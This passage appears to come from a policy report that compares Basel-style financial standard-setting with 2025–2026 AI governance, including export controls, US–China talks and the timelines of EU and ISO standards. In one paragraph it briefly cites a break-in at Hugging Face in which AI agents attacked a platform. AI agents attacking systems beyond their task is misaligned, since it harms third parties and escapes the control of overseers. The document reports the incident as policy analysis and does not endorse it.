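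These controls are meant to slow a rival, and a Chinese developer cannot get the chips by testing its models more carefully. The closest attempt to copy the banking method was a rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It limited chip exports to most countries but let companies import more if their data centres met American security standards. It would also have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. Even this rule was mainly meant to prevent theft and diversion, so a data centre could have met its standards while running a model that nobody had tested for dangerous capabilities.

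In June 2026 the American government applied export controls to finished AI models. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), a directive of 12 June suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic said it would have to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after the Commerce Department reviewed the national security concerns, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

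A home government can therefore take a frontier model off the market worldwide almost at once, without a treaty or a new law. National security concerns can overlap with safety, for example if officials fear that foreigners will use a model for cyberattacks. But the directive excluded people by nationality, so if Anthropic had been able to separate its customers that way, an American criminal would still have been free to use the models. The directive also gave other developers no published standard they could meet to avoid a similar order.

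### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 and restrict exports of the other 26. Under Chinese law, a company needs a government licence to export a restricted technology.

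*China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) reports that the prohibited list includes the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and agents designed for settings such as military systems. Models with at least 2 trillion parameters, or with certain world-leading capabilities, could go on the restricted list. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size, though the draft does not name any models.

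The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse, keep AI under human control and protect national security. How well the draft serves the first two aims depends on what counts as an export. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the controls would apply when a company deploys a restricted model overseas, but not when people abroad use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Safety is one argument for this distinction, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers can watch for abuse and cut off users, but the draft would not require it to do either. The distinction also fits the simpler aim of letting Chinese companies sell AI services abroad while keeping the technology at home.

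These controls would give Beijing a say over some of the few frontier models that Washington cannot order off the market. The two governments have begun to discuss AI safety with each other, but neither has yet made exports depend on a shared safety test.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows that a home government can also use its leverage against a developer that wants stricter limits on the use of its model. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, without the limits on weapons and surveillance that the company sought. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the military's use of Claude and contractors'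 use of it in Pentagon work.

The courts split because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations, and Anthropic challenged one in San Francisco and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington. The appeals court sided with the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had sufficient grounds to consider Claude's continued integration into its systems a national security risk, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Both decisions can stand for now because the two courts ruled on different legal bases.

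On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that the department did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

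The Pentagon can reasonably argue that elected governments, rather than their suppliers, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. It could have acted on that view by buying from another company. The designation went further by also affecting Anthropic's business with other defence contractors.

Bank supervisors rarely face this conflict of interest, because they have little reason to punish a bank for holding more capital than the minimum and are not among its most important customers. By contrast, a government that buys AI for its armed forces may want fewer restrictions on a model than the developer does. If Congress gave the executive broad power to license frontier models, a future administration could use it to demand the removal of safeguards as easily as to require them. Published criteria and a right to appeal would reduce that risk, though Anthropic's case shows how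 long an appeal can take.

### What the European Union can demand

The European Union has a large market but few frontier developers and little computing power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing power at only about 5% in 2031. The EU's main leverage is therefore access to its market, as it was for the United States and Britain with Japanese banks. Foreign developers that want to sell their most capable models in Europe have to comply with the AI Act or risk losing that access.

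Access to the European market can influence companies' behaviour far beyond Europe. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for companies' habit of following EU rules everywhere because a single product is cheaper to make than several. The effect should be fairly strong for safety tests, because a developer that has tested a model for Europe has the results for every other market too. It should be weaker for limits on how people use a model, because a developer can switch a feature off for European customers and leave it on elsewhere.

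A developer can also keep its models out of a market. In 2024 Meta withheld the rights to its image-reading Llama models from people and companies based in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. A large international bank in 1987 could hardly have stayed out of New York, because it needed dollars. As late as 2000, according to Simmons, about 85% of the world's foreign exchange transactions involved the dollar. An AI developer that leaves Europe loses customers but keeps its chips, its researchers and its other markets. The EU can probably make developers pay for tests and paperwork, but if it told a company to delay its best model for a long time, the company might release it elsewhere first.

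### Models that anyone can download

All these levers work best when a company keeps its model on its own servers. Some developers instead publish the weights, so anyone can download and run the model. The best open-weight models now come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leading closed models.

Such a model crosses a border as an ordinary file. If each of its 2 trillion parameters takes up four bits, the model is one terabyte and fits on a portable hard drive. Running it quickly takes a server or two full of specialised chips, so export controls can still limit how many people use it at scale. But many companies and universities already have such servers, and others can rent them. A foreign bank, by contrast, needs premises, staff and a licence, which the host country can revoke.

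The host country can still regulate the businesses that offer an open-weight model to its public. It can also order websites and cloud companies within its borders to remove the model. Law-abiding companies will mostly obey, but someone planning a cyberattack can use a private copy and can often remove the developer's safeguards from it. The developer cannot recall that copy, even if its own government orders it to.

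The home government has much more power before a model is released. In July 2026 the consultancy Trivium China discussed reports that China's commerce ministry had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls that could change how the country's companies release their weights. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to a state media account cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). A registration requirement at least gives officials a chance to ask for test results.

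It is unclear how much the October draft would add. AsiaOne reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. China has a commercial reason to be lenient, because developers around the world use its models as a cheaper alternative to American ones. The United States could block Chinese models from its own market, but it could not stop people in other countries from downloading them.

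## Rivalry between states and the limits of technical cooperation

The United States and China would need each other's help to keep dangerous models from spreading, but each is the other's main rival in AI. Rival governments have cooperated on financial standards for decades, largely through depoliticisation. Leaders hand a dispute to specialists, who discuss it in technical language and mostly in private. The leaders then only have to endorse the result.

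Depoliticisation lets governments leave officials to negotiate a risk weight, a definition or a starting date, instead of having ministers quarrel in public over whose banks should pay for a new rule. Few voters follow such details, so officials can make concessions without being accused at home of surrendering. The countries' interests still conflict, and the method works only while leaders care more about avoiding a public fight than about the outcome.

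### China's seat and Russia's suspension

The Basel Committee invited China to join in March 2009, and China became a founding member of the FSB a month later. It has kept both seats through the trade war that began in 2018 and the American export controls on chips of 2022. An expert from China helped grade American capital rules in 2014, and China introduced the final part of Basel III before the European Union did.

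A 2015 FSB standard shows how specialists can handle a dispute. The FSB wanted the largest banks to issue more debt that authorities could write off, or turn into shares, if a bank failed. Chinese banks relied mostly on deposits and would have struggled to sell so much of this debt at home. The standard therefore gave banks based in emerging economies until 2025 to meet the first minimum, six years longer than other banks. Only Chinese banks qualified for the extension at the time, but it applied to emerging economies in general, so no government had to defend a special favour to Beijing.

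China also had its own reasons to stay. Its banks wanted to expand abroad, and membership gave its officials a say in rules that foreign supervisors would apply to those banks anyway. Depoliticisation made cooperation easier, but the Chinese government already stood to gain from cooperating.

Russia joined the Basel Committee in the same round of invitations as China. In March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, the BIS suspended the Russian central bank's access to its services and meetings, and Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Neither measure was a response to how Russia supervised its banks. Russia is still formally one of the Committee's 28 jurisdictions, but its officials cannot take part in meetings that the BIS hosts.

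Climate work, by contrast, failed because climate policy became too partisan in Washington for central bankers to treat it as routine, even though the technical questions had changed little since 2020. The Federal Reserve joined the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and supervisors that studies climate risks, in December 2020. It left in January 2025, three days before Donald Trump's second inauguration, saying the group's work had grown beyond the Federal Reserve's legal mandate. That June the Basel Committee published a framework for disclosing banks' climate risks but made it voluntary.

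In both cases the remaining members continued their other work. A war or a change of government can remove a member or a topic from a financial network without ending it.

### Why a test result is harder to share than a capital ratio

American officials can learn something about a Chinese bank from its capital ratio, but very little about China's armed forces. A frontier model is different because a company can sell businesses the same model that the armed forces use for planning and an intelligence agency uses to look for weaknesses in foreign computer networks.

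Suppose an AI safety institute finds that a new model can break into a common type of power-station control system. Its staff would want to delay the model's release and warn operators everywhere. An intelligence agency in the same government might prefer to keep the weakness secret so that it could exploit it. Sharing the full result with a rival state would also reveal how capable the country's best model was.

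American policy already treats some of this information as secret. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The order creates a classified process for designating "covered frontier models" and a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency lead this work. NIST is only consulted, and it is unclear whether its AI centre will be able to use the new access in its own evaluations. When the centre meets foreign institutes, it may therefore lack the most important results or not be free to discuss them.

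Secrecy also affects what each side expects from the talks. In July, former American officials defended a renewed dialogue with China partly because it would give the United States insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This is a sensible argument to make to sceptics in Washington, but it gives Chinese officials a good reason to reveal less.

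The choice of negotiators has also brought AI closer to politics. According to an analysis from Fudan University, the first official AI talks between the United States and China, in Geneva in 2024, followed the practices of science diplomacy. In 2026, trade negotiators took over most of the coordination because they already met often through a stable channel. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads for the United States and has met Vice-Premier He Lifeng of China. Both can reach their leaders quickly, while scientists and bank supervisors usually cannot. But they also bargain over tariffs and farm goods, so either side could delay an AI agreement to win concessions on other issues.

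The United Nations has tried to keep its scientific work on AI apart from such bargaining. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and presented its first report in Geneva in July. Tanner and colleagues report that the panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise its evidence. This makes the report easier for rival governments to accept but leaves them without a standard to adopt, whereas in finance the specialists who study a problem also draft the rule.

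### Shared fear as a basis for narrow deals

Many specialists in the United States and China think limited agreements are possible because both countries fear accidents and terrorists. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, part of a collection from Tsinghua University, Xiao Qian argues that a government may struggle to tell whether a foreign AI system has malfunctioned or attacked on purpose. She also worries that AI could give small groups biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories used to have. Neither development would benefit Washington or Beijing. The full collection, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), recommends better communication about major incidents and joint discussion of safety testing.

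The break-in at Hugging Face shows how the first danger could arise. OpenAI's agents attacked an American platform, and investigators could question an American company about it. If the agents had broken into a Chinese bank instead, officials in Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether the American government was responsible. A prompt warning from Washington would have helped, and Washington could have given it without disclosing how the model worked.

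Sun Chenghao, in the same collection, is more cautious about military subjects. He doesn't expect either country to be open about its nuclear forces soon. He wants officials to build on the principle that humans must control nuclear weapons, which Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed in November 2024. He sees more room for cooperation on risks such as loss of control over advanced systems and misuse by terrorists.

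Experts quoted in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) also saw potential for cooperation in crisis management and cybersecurity, despite American accusations that Chinese companies steal AI technology.

A narrow agreement can still fail when the two sides need it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the telephone line worked. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) therefore argues that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. Officials who have exchanged minor warnings for several years would at least know whom to call and have some basis for judging whether the other side was telling the truth.

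### Summit texts and the May agreement

The United States and China have not consistently signed the same texts at the AI summits. Both signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023. China attended the ministers' meeting at Seoul in 2024 but did not sign its statement. At the Paris summit of February 2025, China joined about 60 signatories of a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused. Britain objected that the text was too vague on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation.

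The two governments made more progress in bilateral talks. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI as part of a broader promise of "strategic stability". The two sides understood that promise differently. In *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*, Liu compared their official accounts and found that Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine.

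### Rival groups in the summer

On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. China proposed the organization a year earlier and will host its headquarters. The United States is not a member. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that Xi told a conference there that countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Three months later, China's ministries cited national security when they proposed export controls on AI.

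The organisation's practical importance is uncertain. Xi promised to use it to help align global rules and technical standards, which could make it a competitor to the Network. Capelouto also cites the technology analyst Kyle Chan, who thinks China's AI diplomacy has little substance so far. The US State Department objected that countries which accept Chinese help end up depending on Chinese infrastructure and following poor technical standards.

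Washington has organised its own group, Pax Silica, to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other materials for AI. It had 24 signatories by the end of June. At its summit that month, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI growth. Neither group prevents countries from working with both sides, and some may do so. AI developers and governments buying AI might eventually be able to choose the testing standard that suits them best. A government that dislikes the Basel Committee's bank capital standards has no serious alternative.

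Both powers took part in the consensus statement that the G20's innovation ministers issued on 2 September. According to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), the statement covers innovation policy, worker training, intellectual property, technical standards and supply-chain investment. Nearly every government wants more investment and better-trained workers, so agreement on these points gives little indication of whether the same ministers could accept a limit on dangerous models.

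### Incident alerts and the Call for Control

Expectations for the September talks were modest. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, had predicted that the two sides would try to agree on definitions of basic terms such as "frontier model" (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

Bessent and He met in Manhattan on 20 September. The United States proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. It kept chip export controls out of the discussion, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it would accept the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Separating the two subjects slightly depoliticised the talks, because it let officials work on accidents without first settling the larger dispute over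 chips.

Four days later Trump and Xi met at the White House and agreed to establish the alert channel. They also set up a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after the Trump administration's preferred term for the technology. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

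The leaders of 21 other countries and the European Commission wanted to go further. That same month, they issued the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which asks for mandatory testing. Neither the United States nor China, whose developers train nearly all frontier models, had signed it at its launch. Its supporters can still require tests in their own markets, as the European Union does, but without those two countries the Call gives nobody new authority over a model before its developer releases it or uses it internally.

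In November the United States and eight partners reached an agreement on AI supply chains. Like Pax Silica, it brings together governments that want to depend less on China. Such cooperation grows stronger as the rivalry gets worse.

### The dialogue in December 2026

The November talks were supposed to settle more of the detail. In October, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that people close to the Chinese negotiators saw several practical tasks. The two countries would first have to define a major risk and decide which kinds of model behaviour counted as a serious loss of control. They would also have to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what would happen if a government failed to report one.

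On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

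Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi's call for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control. Bessent announced a more specific result the next day, an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

Bessent described this agreement in two ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first referred to "any military decisions", but later said that no major military operation should start without a human involved. If a general ordered an attack and AI-controlled drones then chose their own targets, the attack would meet the second description but probably not the first. By late November neither government had explained how the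 pledge would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

| Subject | Agreed by early December 2026 | Not publicly settled |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | A dialogue on risks and benefits | Shared definitions of a frontier model and a major risk |
| Incidents | A direct channel for alerts | Staffing, thresholds, deadlines and the response to an alert |
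| Testing before release | Bessent expects an exchange of methods | Any common test or duty on developers |
| Military use | Human involvement in decisions, by Bessent's account | Which decisions, and how either side could check |
| Advanced chips | Nothing on safety conditions | The dispute over export controls itself |

The dialogue has so far survived the dispute over chips. The US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, and Xi still received Trump three days later. In the interview where he announced the military agreement, Bessent said that American developers needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will have to divide their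 attention between AI and tariffs.

Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposes that China and the United States discuss a more ambitious subject, namely what developers must do before they release a system. An agreement on that would be closer to a Basel standard than anything on the current agenda, because both governments would have to impose it on companies at home.

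### The tasks that rivalry has spared

The cooperation on AI that has survived requires little of either power. Officials can exchange general testing methods without showing each other their best models, and a government can decide what to reveal before it warns the other about an accident. Broad principles survive too, partly because each side can interpret them as it likes. Even this cooperation is less secure than its equivalent in finance, since it depends on two leaders and a few trade negotiators, and nobody has yet tested the alert channel in a public crisis.

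American and Chinese financial officials may also be able to deal with a small part of the problem at the FSB, where both countries already have seats. Its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, warned G20 finance ministers about AI shortly before the September talks. Many financial institutions depend on the same few models and cloud providers, so a weakness in one of them could spread quickly (Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*). The officials could compare such weaknesses as a matter of financial stability. They could ask banks which models they use and how they would cope without them, but they have no authority over how a developer trains or tests a model.

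Rivalry between the United States and China has blocked the kinds of cooperation that would restrict what either country can build. The two countries have no common body for testing frontier models, no published arrangement for examining each other's models before release, and no shared limit on dangerous capabilities. China could accept Basel's capital rules and still have larger banks than any other country. A limit on AI capabilities, by contrast, might require the leading country to stop while its rival caught up, and neither government has shown that it would trust the other to stop at the same point.

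## The speed of standard-setting and the speed of AI

Even governments that trust each other need years to agree on a standard and put it into force. First, someone has to notice a problem that existing rules don't cover. Officials then negotiate a text, each country writes it into domestic rules, and firms usually get time to comply. These four stages are slow for different reasons, so what speeds up one may not speed up the others.

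### Basel III's eleven years

Basel III raised the common equity requirement from 2% to 7% of risk-weighted assets, including the conservation buffer. The Basel Committee's *Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision announces higher global minimum capital* (2010) contains the schedule for the last two stages in the table.

| Stage | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the problem | August 2007, when lending between banks began to seize up | December 2009, when the Committee published its proposals | 28 months |
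| Agreeing the text | December 2009 | September 2010 | 9 months |
| Writing domestic rules | September 2010 | January 2013 | 28 months |
| Phasing in | January 2013 | January 2019 | 72 months |

The starting date is debatable, since some economists had warned well before 2007 that banks held too little capital. The European Union and the United States also began a year late, in January 2014.

Negotiation was the shortest stage, although 27 countries had to agree. According to Mondaq (2010), the governors approved the December proposals with several changes in July 2010 and settled the ratios and dates in September. The Committee already had a capital ratio to revise, and many of the governments involved had just paid to rescue banks. Phasing in the new requirements took more than half of the eleven years.

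### What the long phase-in achieved

A study by the Committee had found that large banks would need significant extra capital to meet the new standard. The governors wanted banks to raise it from retained profits and new shares while continuing to lend.

A hypothetical bank with risk-weighted assets of $100 billion and common equity of $3.5 billion would have just enough equity for the first step in January 2013. It would need another $3.5 billion to reach 7%, which it could build up over six years by retaining about $580 million of profit a year. If it had to comply at once and could not sell shares, it would have to halve its risk-weighted assets, mainly by lending less.

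The long schedule also helped win consent. Third World Resurgence reported that Germany was the only member to reserve its position in July 2010, until the Committee had settled the ratios and the phase-in. Germany reportedly signed in September. The ratios may have mattered as much to Germany as the dates, but the schedule contained several concessions. For example, capital that governments had already put into banks would count until 2018, and banks could phase out older types of capital over ten years.

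Supervisors used the time to test the less familiar parts of the package. They planned to monitor the leverage ratio from 2011, have banks disclose it from 2015, correct it if needed in 2017 and make it a binding minimum in 2018. If the 3% minimum had proved badly wrong, they could have changed it before any bank had to comply.

Because of the wait, a new crisis in 2014 would have hit banks with less capital than the Basel Committee thought they needed. The Committee limited this risk by allowing national authorities to move faster. It could also assume that bank loans would be much the same in 2019, which AI regulators cannot assume about models. If governments had agreed on a limit for AI models when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and then followed Basel III's timetable, the limit would take full effect in July 2031.

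### Three AI texts

| Text | Work began | Text finished | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Network's guidance for outside evaluators | November 2024 | July 2026 | 20 months |
| EN 18286, a European standard on quality management | May 2023 | July 2026 | 38 months |
| ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on AI management | Probably about August 2020 | December 2023 | About 40 months |

The Network spent most of its 20 months on the first stage, finding problems through its joint tests. Its members agreed on general principles after meeting in December 2025 and finished the full guidance the following July. Once they knew what they wanted to write, they worked about as quickly as the Basel negotiators, but their guidance was voluntary, so it needed no domestic rules or phase-in.

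Fort predicted in 2024 that a group of countries much like the Network would respond to changes in AI faster than a worldwide body, though with less legitimacy. The table fits that prediction, but the comparison is rough because the three texts serve different purposes.

EN 18286 supports the part of the AI Act that covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. It sets out how a provider should organise and document its work, but does not set safety limits for frontier models. Two private European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write such standards at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has checked a standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement.

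The Commission made its request in May 2023, more than a year before the final Act appeared, so the experts began work on requirements that could still change. The Commission set a deadline of April 2025 and later moved it to August 2026. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to national officials, says the work was delayed because the subject was complex and had no precedent, the committee wanted consensus among very different groups, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard.

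The public consultation on EN 18286 did not open until October 2025. Digital Policy Alert records that CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026 and that it took legal effect on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) called it the first standard published to support the Act.

The European Union's high-risk AI rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. It cites late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. European legislators added this time because earlier stages had overrun, whereas Basel III's governors planned their long phase-in from the start. The extra time still has some use, since without standards each company would have had to guess what the law required.

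The regulation also makes a concession similar to Basel's treatment of old capital. If a high-risk system was on the market before the new rules apply, a company can generally keep selling it without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Basel III reduced the old capital that banks could count by a tenth each year, but this exemption does not shrink over time.

ISO/IEC 42001 comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO (2023) describes it as the first standard for AI management systems, meaning an organisation's policies and procedures for developing or using AI responsibly. According to Standards Norway's training course *Opplæringstrinn II*, ISO's default process takes up to 36 months and its shortest takes nine. ISO published the standard on 18 December 2023, almost four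 months after its due date. If the project followed the default process, it began in about August 2020, over two years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

Adoption took longer still. A European version of the ISO standard became a national standard in Slovenia in May 2026, more than two years after the original. Companies did not have to wait, because they can follow an ISO standard as soon as it is published. Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the ISO standard did not fully fit the AI Act, which is one reason Europe needed EN 18286.

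### How far AI moved in 20 months

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out in September 2024. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since then.

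At that rate, the best score rose by about 23 points (14 × 20/12) between the Network's launch and its first guidance, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The highest score of any individual model rose by a similar amount, almost 26 points, from 136.6 for OpenAI's o1-mini when the Network launched to 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. Each score is uncertain by a few points.

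The pace was also hard to foresee. Models without this kind of reasoning had improved by only 6 points a year, so an official planning the Network's work in mid-2024 might have expected a 10-point gain over 20 months.

Costs changed even faster. In "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology", Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score had been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that needed $7,200 of computing when the Network launched would need about $100 when it published its guidance 20 months later, a 72-fold drop (13 to the power of 20/12).

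This estimate depends heavily on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research that found costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold a year on another. If those rates held for 20 months, costs would fall about 200-fold on the first set and 7-fold on the second. Even a 7-fold fall matters for a safety rule, because an ability that only a few wealthy companies can afford while officials draft the rule may be cheap for small groups by the time the rule applies.

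The 23 points are good evidence that particular tests are out of date. A benchmark that separated strong models from weak ones in November 2024 may be too easy for all the leading models by July 2026. But the figure does not show that the Network's guidance was out of date, because advice to keep full logs or report a margin of error applies equally well to models that score 137 and 162. The index measures general capability, so it also cannot show how much more dangerous models had become in specific areas such as biology.

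The scope of the guidance is better evidence of delay. The guidance largely left out AI agents, although the Network had jointly tested them a year earlier. By then, companies were already using agents for long pieces of work. The Network had noticed the problem in time but had not yet agreed on a text.

### Principles and interim guidance

Governments can write principles instead of fixed limits, as in the consensus that AISI published for the Network in February 2026. Under it, evaluators should make their tests repeatable, state their uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures. These principles are unlikely to become obsolete when a better model comes out. But they will last partly because they leave open the hardest question an examiner would face, which is whether a model is too dangerous to release.

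Before the 2007–09 crisis, Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) relied heavily on principles rather than detailed rules. In March 2009, after the government had rescued several banks, the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, acknowledged that a purely principles-based system had limits. American banks also failed under much more detailed rules, so reliance on principles cannot have been the whole problem.

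Interim guidance gives people something to use while negotiations continue. The American institute's draft, which the Network later built on, was open for public comment by February 2026, according to NIST. Evaluators who started early used the draft for at least five months, though they risked having to redo some work when the final text came out.

Even interim guidance can be late. The European Commission was supposed to explain by 2 February 2026 which systems count as high-risk. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* (2026) reported that the Commission had missed a deadline for the second time because officials needed more time to take account of comments.

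### Thresholds that move by themselves

Basel III's countercyclical buffer is an extra capital requirement that rises when lending grows too fast. The Basel Committee's guide compares a country's ratio of credit to GDP with its long-term trend. The suggested buffer is zero until the ratio is 2 percentage points above trend, and then rises steadily to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets at 10 points above. At 6 points above trend, the suggested buffer is 1.25%.

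National authorities make the final decision because the formula can give the wrong signal. In a recession, for example, GDP may fall faster than credit, which raises the credit-to-GDP ratio just when banks need relief. But this discretion brings back some of the delay a formula is meant to avoid.

An AI rule could similarly cover every model within 10 points of the best score on Epoch AI's index. The threshold would have been about 127 in November 2024 and about 152 in July 2026. The rule would always cover the newest models without legislators having to amend it each year. But it would have stopped covering GPT-5, which had the top score in August 2025, within a year, even though the model would still be as useful to a criminal as before and similar performance would be much cheaper.

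A fixed threshold has the opposite problem, because it covers more and more models as the technology improves. A moving threshold therefore makes more sense for duties to look for new dangers, and a fixed one for duties to prevent known kinds of misuse.

### Delegation and emergency procedures

Legislators can also let a specialist body update the technical details. The EU's July 2026 regulation lets the Commission revise, without a new law, the list of AI types used in authorising testing bodies. The Commission must consult experts from the member states, and the European Parliament and national governments receive the documents at the same time as those experts.

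This power covers only "non-essential elements" of the law. The Commission can update a technical list quickly, but the disputes most likely to delay an AI standard are about how much risk to accept and who should pay to reduce it. Legislators could delegate those decisions too, but voters would then have less control over them. The Network has no independent secretariat, so it would first need a body to delegate to.

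In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to speed up their work on standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If a public consultation went well, the organisations would skip the usual final vote and leave any comments for the next version of the standard. A company could therefore gain legal protection by following a standard with a fault that a commenter had already pointed out. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs an industry group on AI quality, described heated debates among the experts over working methods and the rules for taking part. EN 18286 is a poor test of the measures because its draft was almost ready for consultation when the organisations adopted them.

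Emergency procedures have worked fastest when they reduced the burden on companies. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, and the postponement became law eight months later, less than a week before the rules would have applied. When the pandemic began, the Basel Committee postponed the last part of Basel III within weeks. Companies rarely object to extra time, so officials have less to negotiate.

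The American order that took two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026 was just as quick, but it was one country's decision about one company. Several governments could tighten a shared standard at that speed only if they first agreed who could trigger the change, what evidence it would require, and when it would expire.

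## Legitimacy failures in financial networks and their AI counterparts

A small group that can quickly tighten a standard has power over companies and countries that never chose that group. Financial standard-setters have had this power for decades, and critics have questioned their right to it for almost as long.

A standard-setter is legitimate when the people who live with its rules have good reason to accept them, even rules they would have voted against. The reason may be that they or their representatives had a say, that the standard-setter decides openly and explains its decisions, or that the rules work. Political scientists call these input, throughput and output legitimacy, and a standard-setter can do well on one and badly on another.

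Kingsbury et al. (2005), in *Global Governance as Administration*, describe growing demands that global regulators consult the public, explain their decisions and allow some form of review, as domestic agencies usually must. *Response to Richard Stewart, Remedying Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance* concedes, however, that these procedures do not make a global regulator legitimate in the way a free election would.

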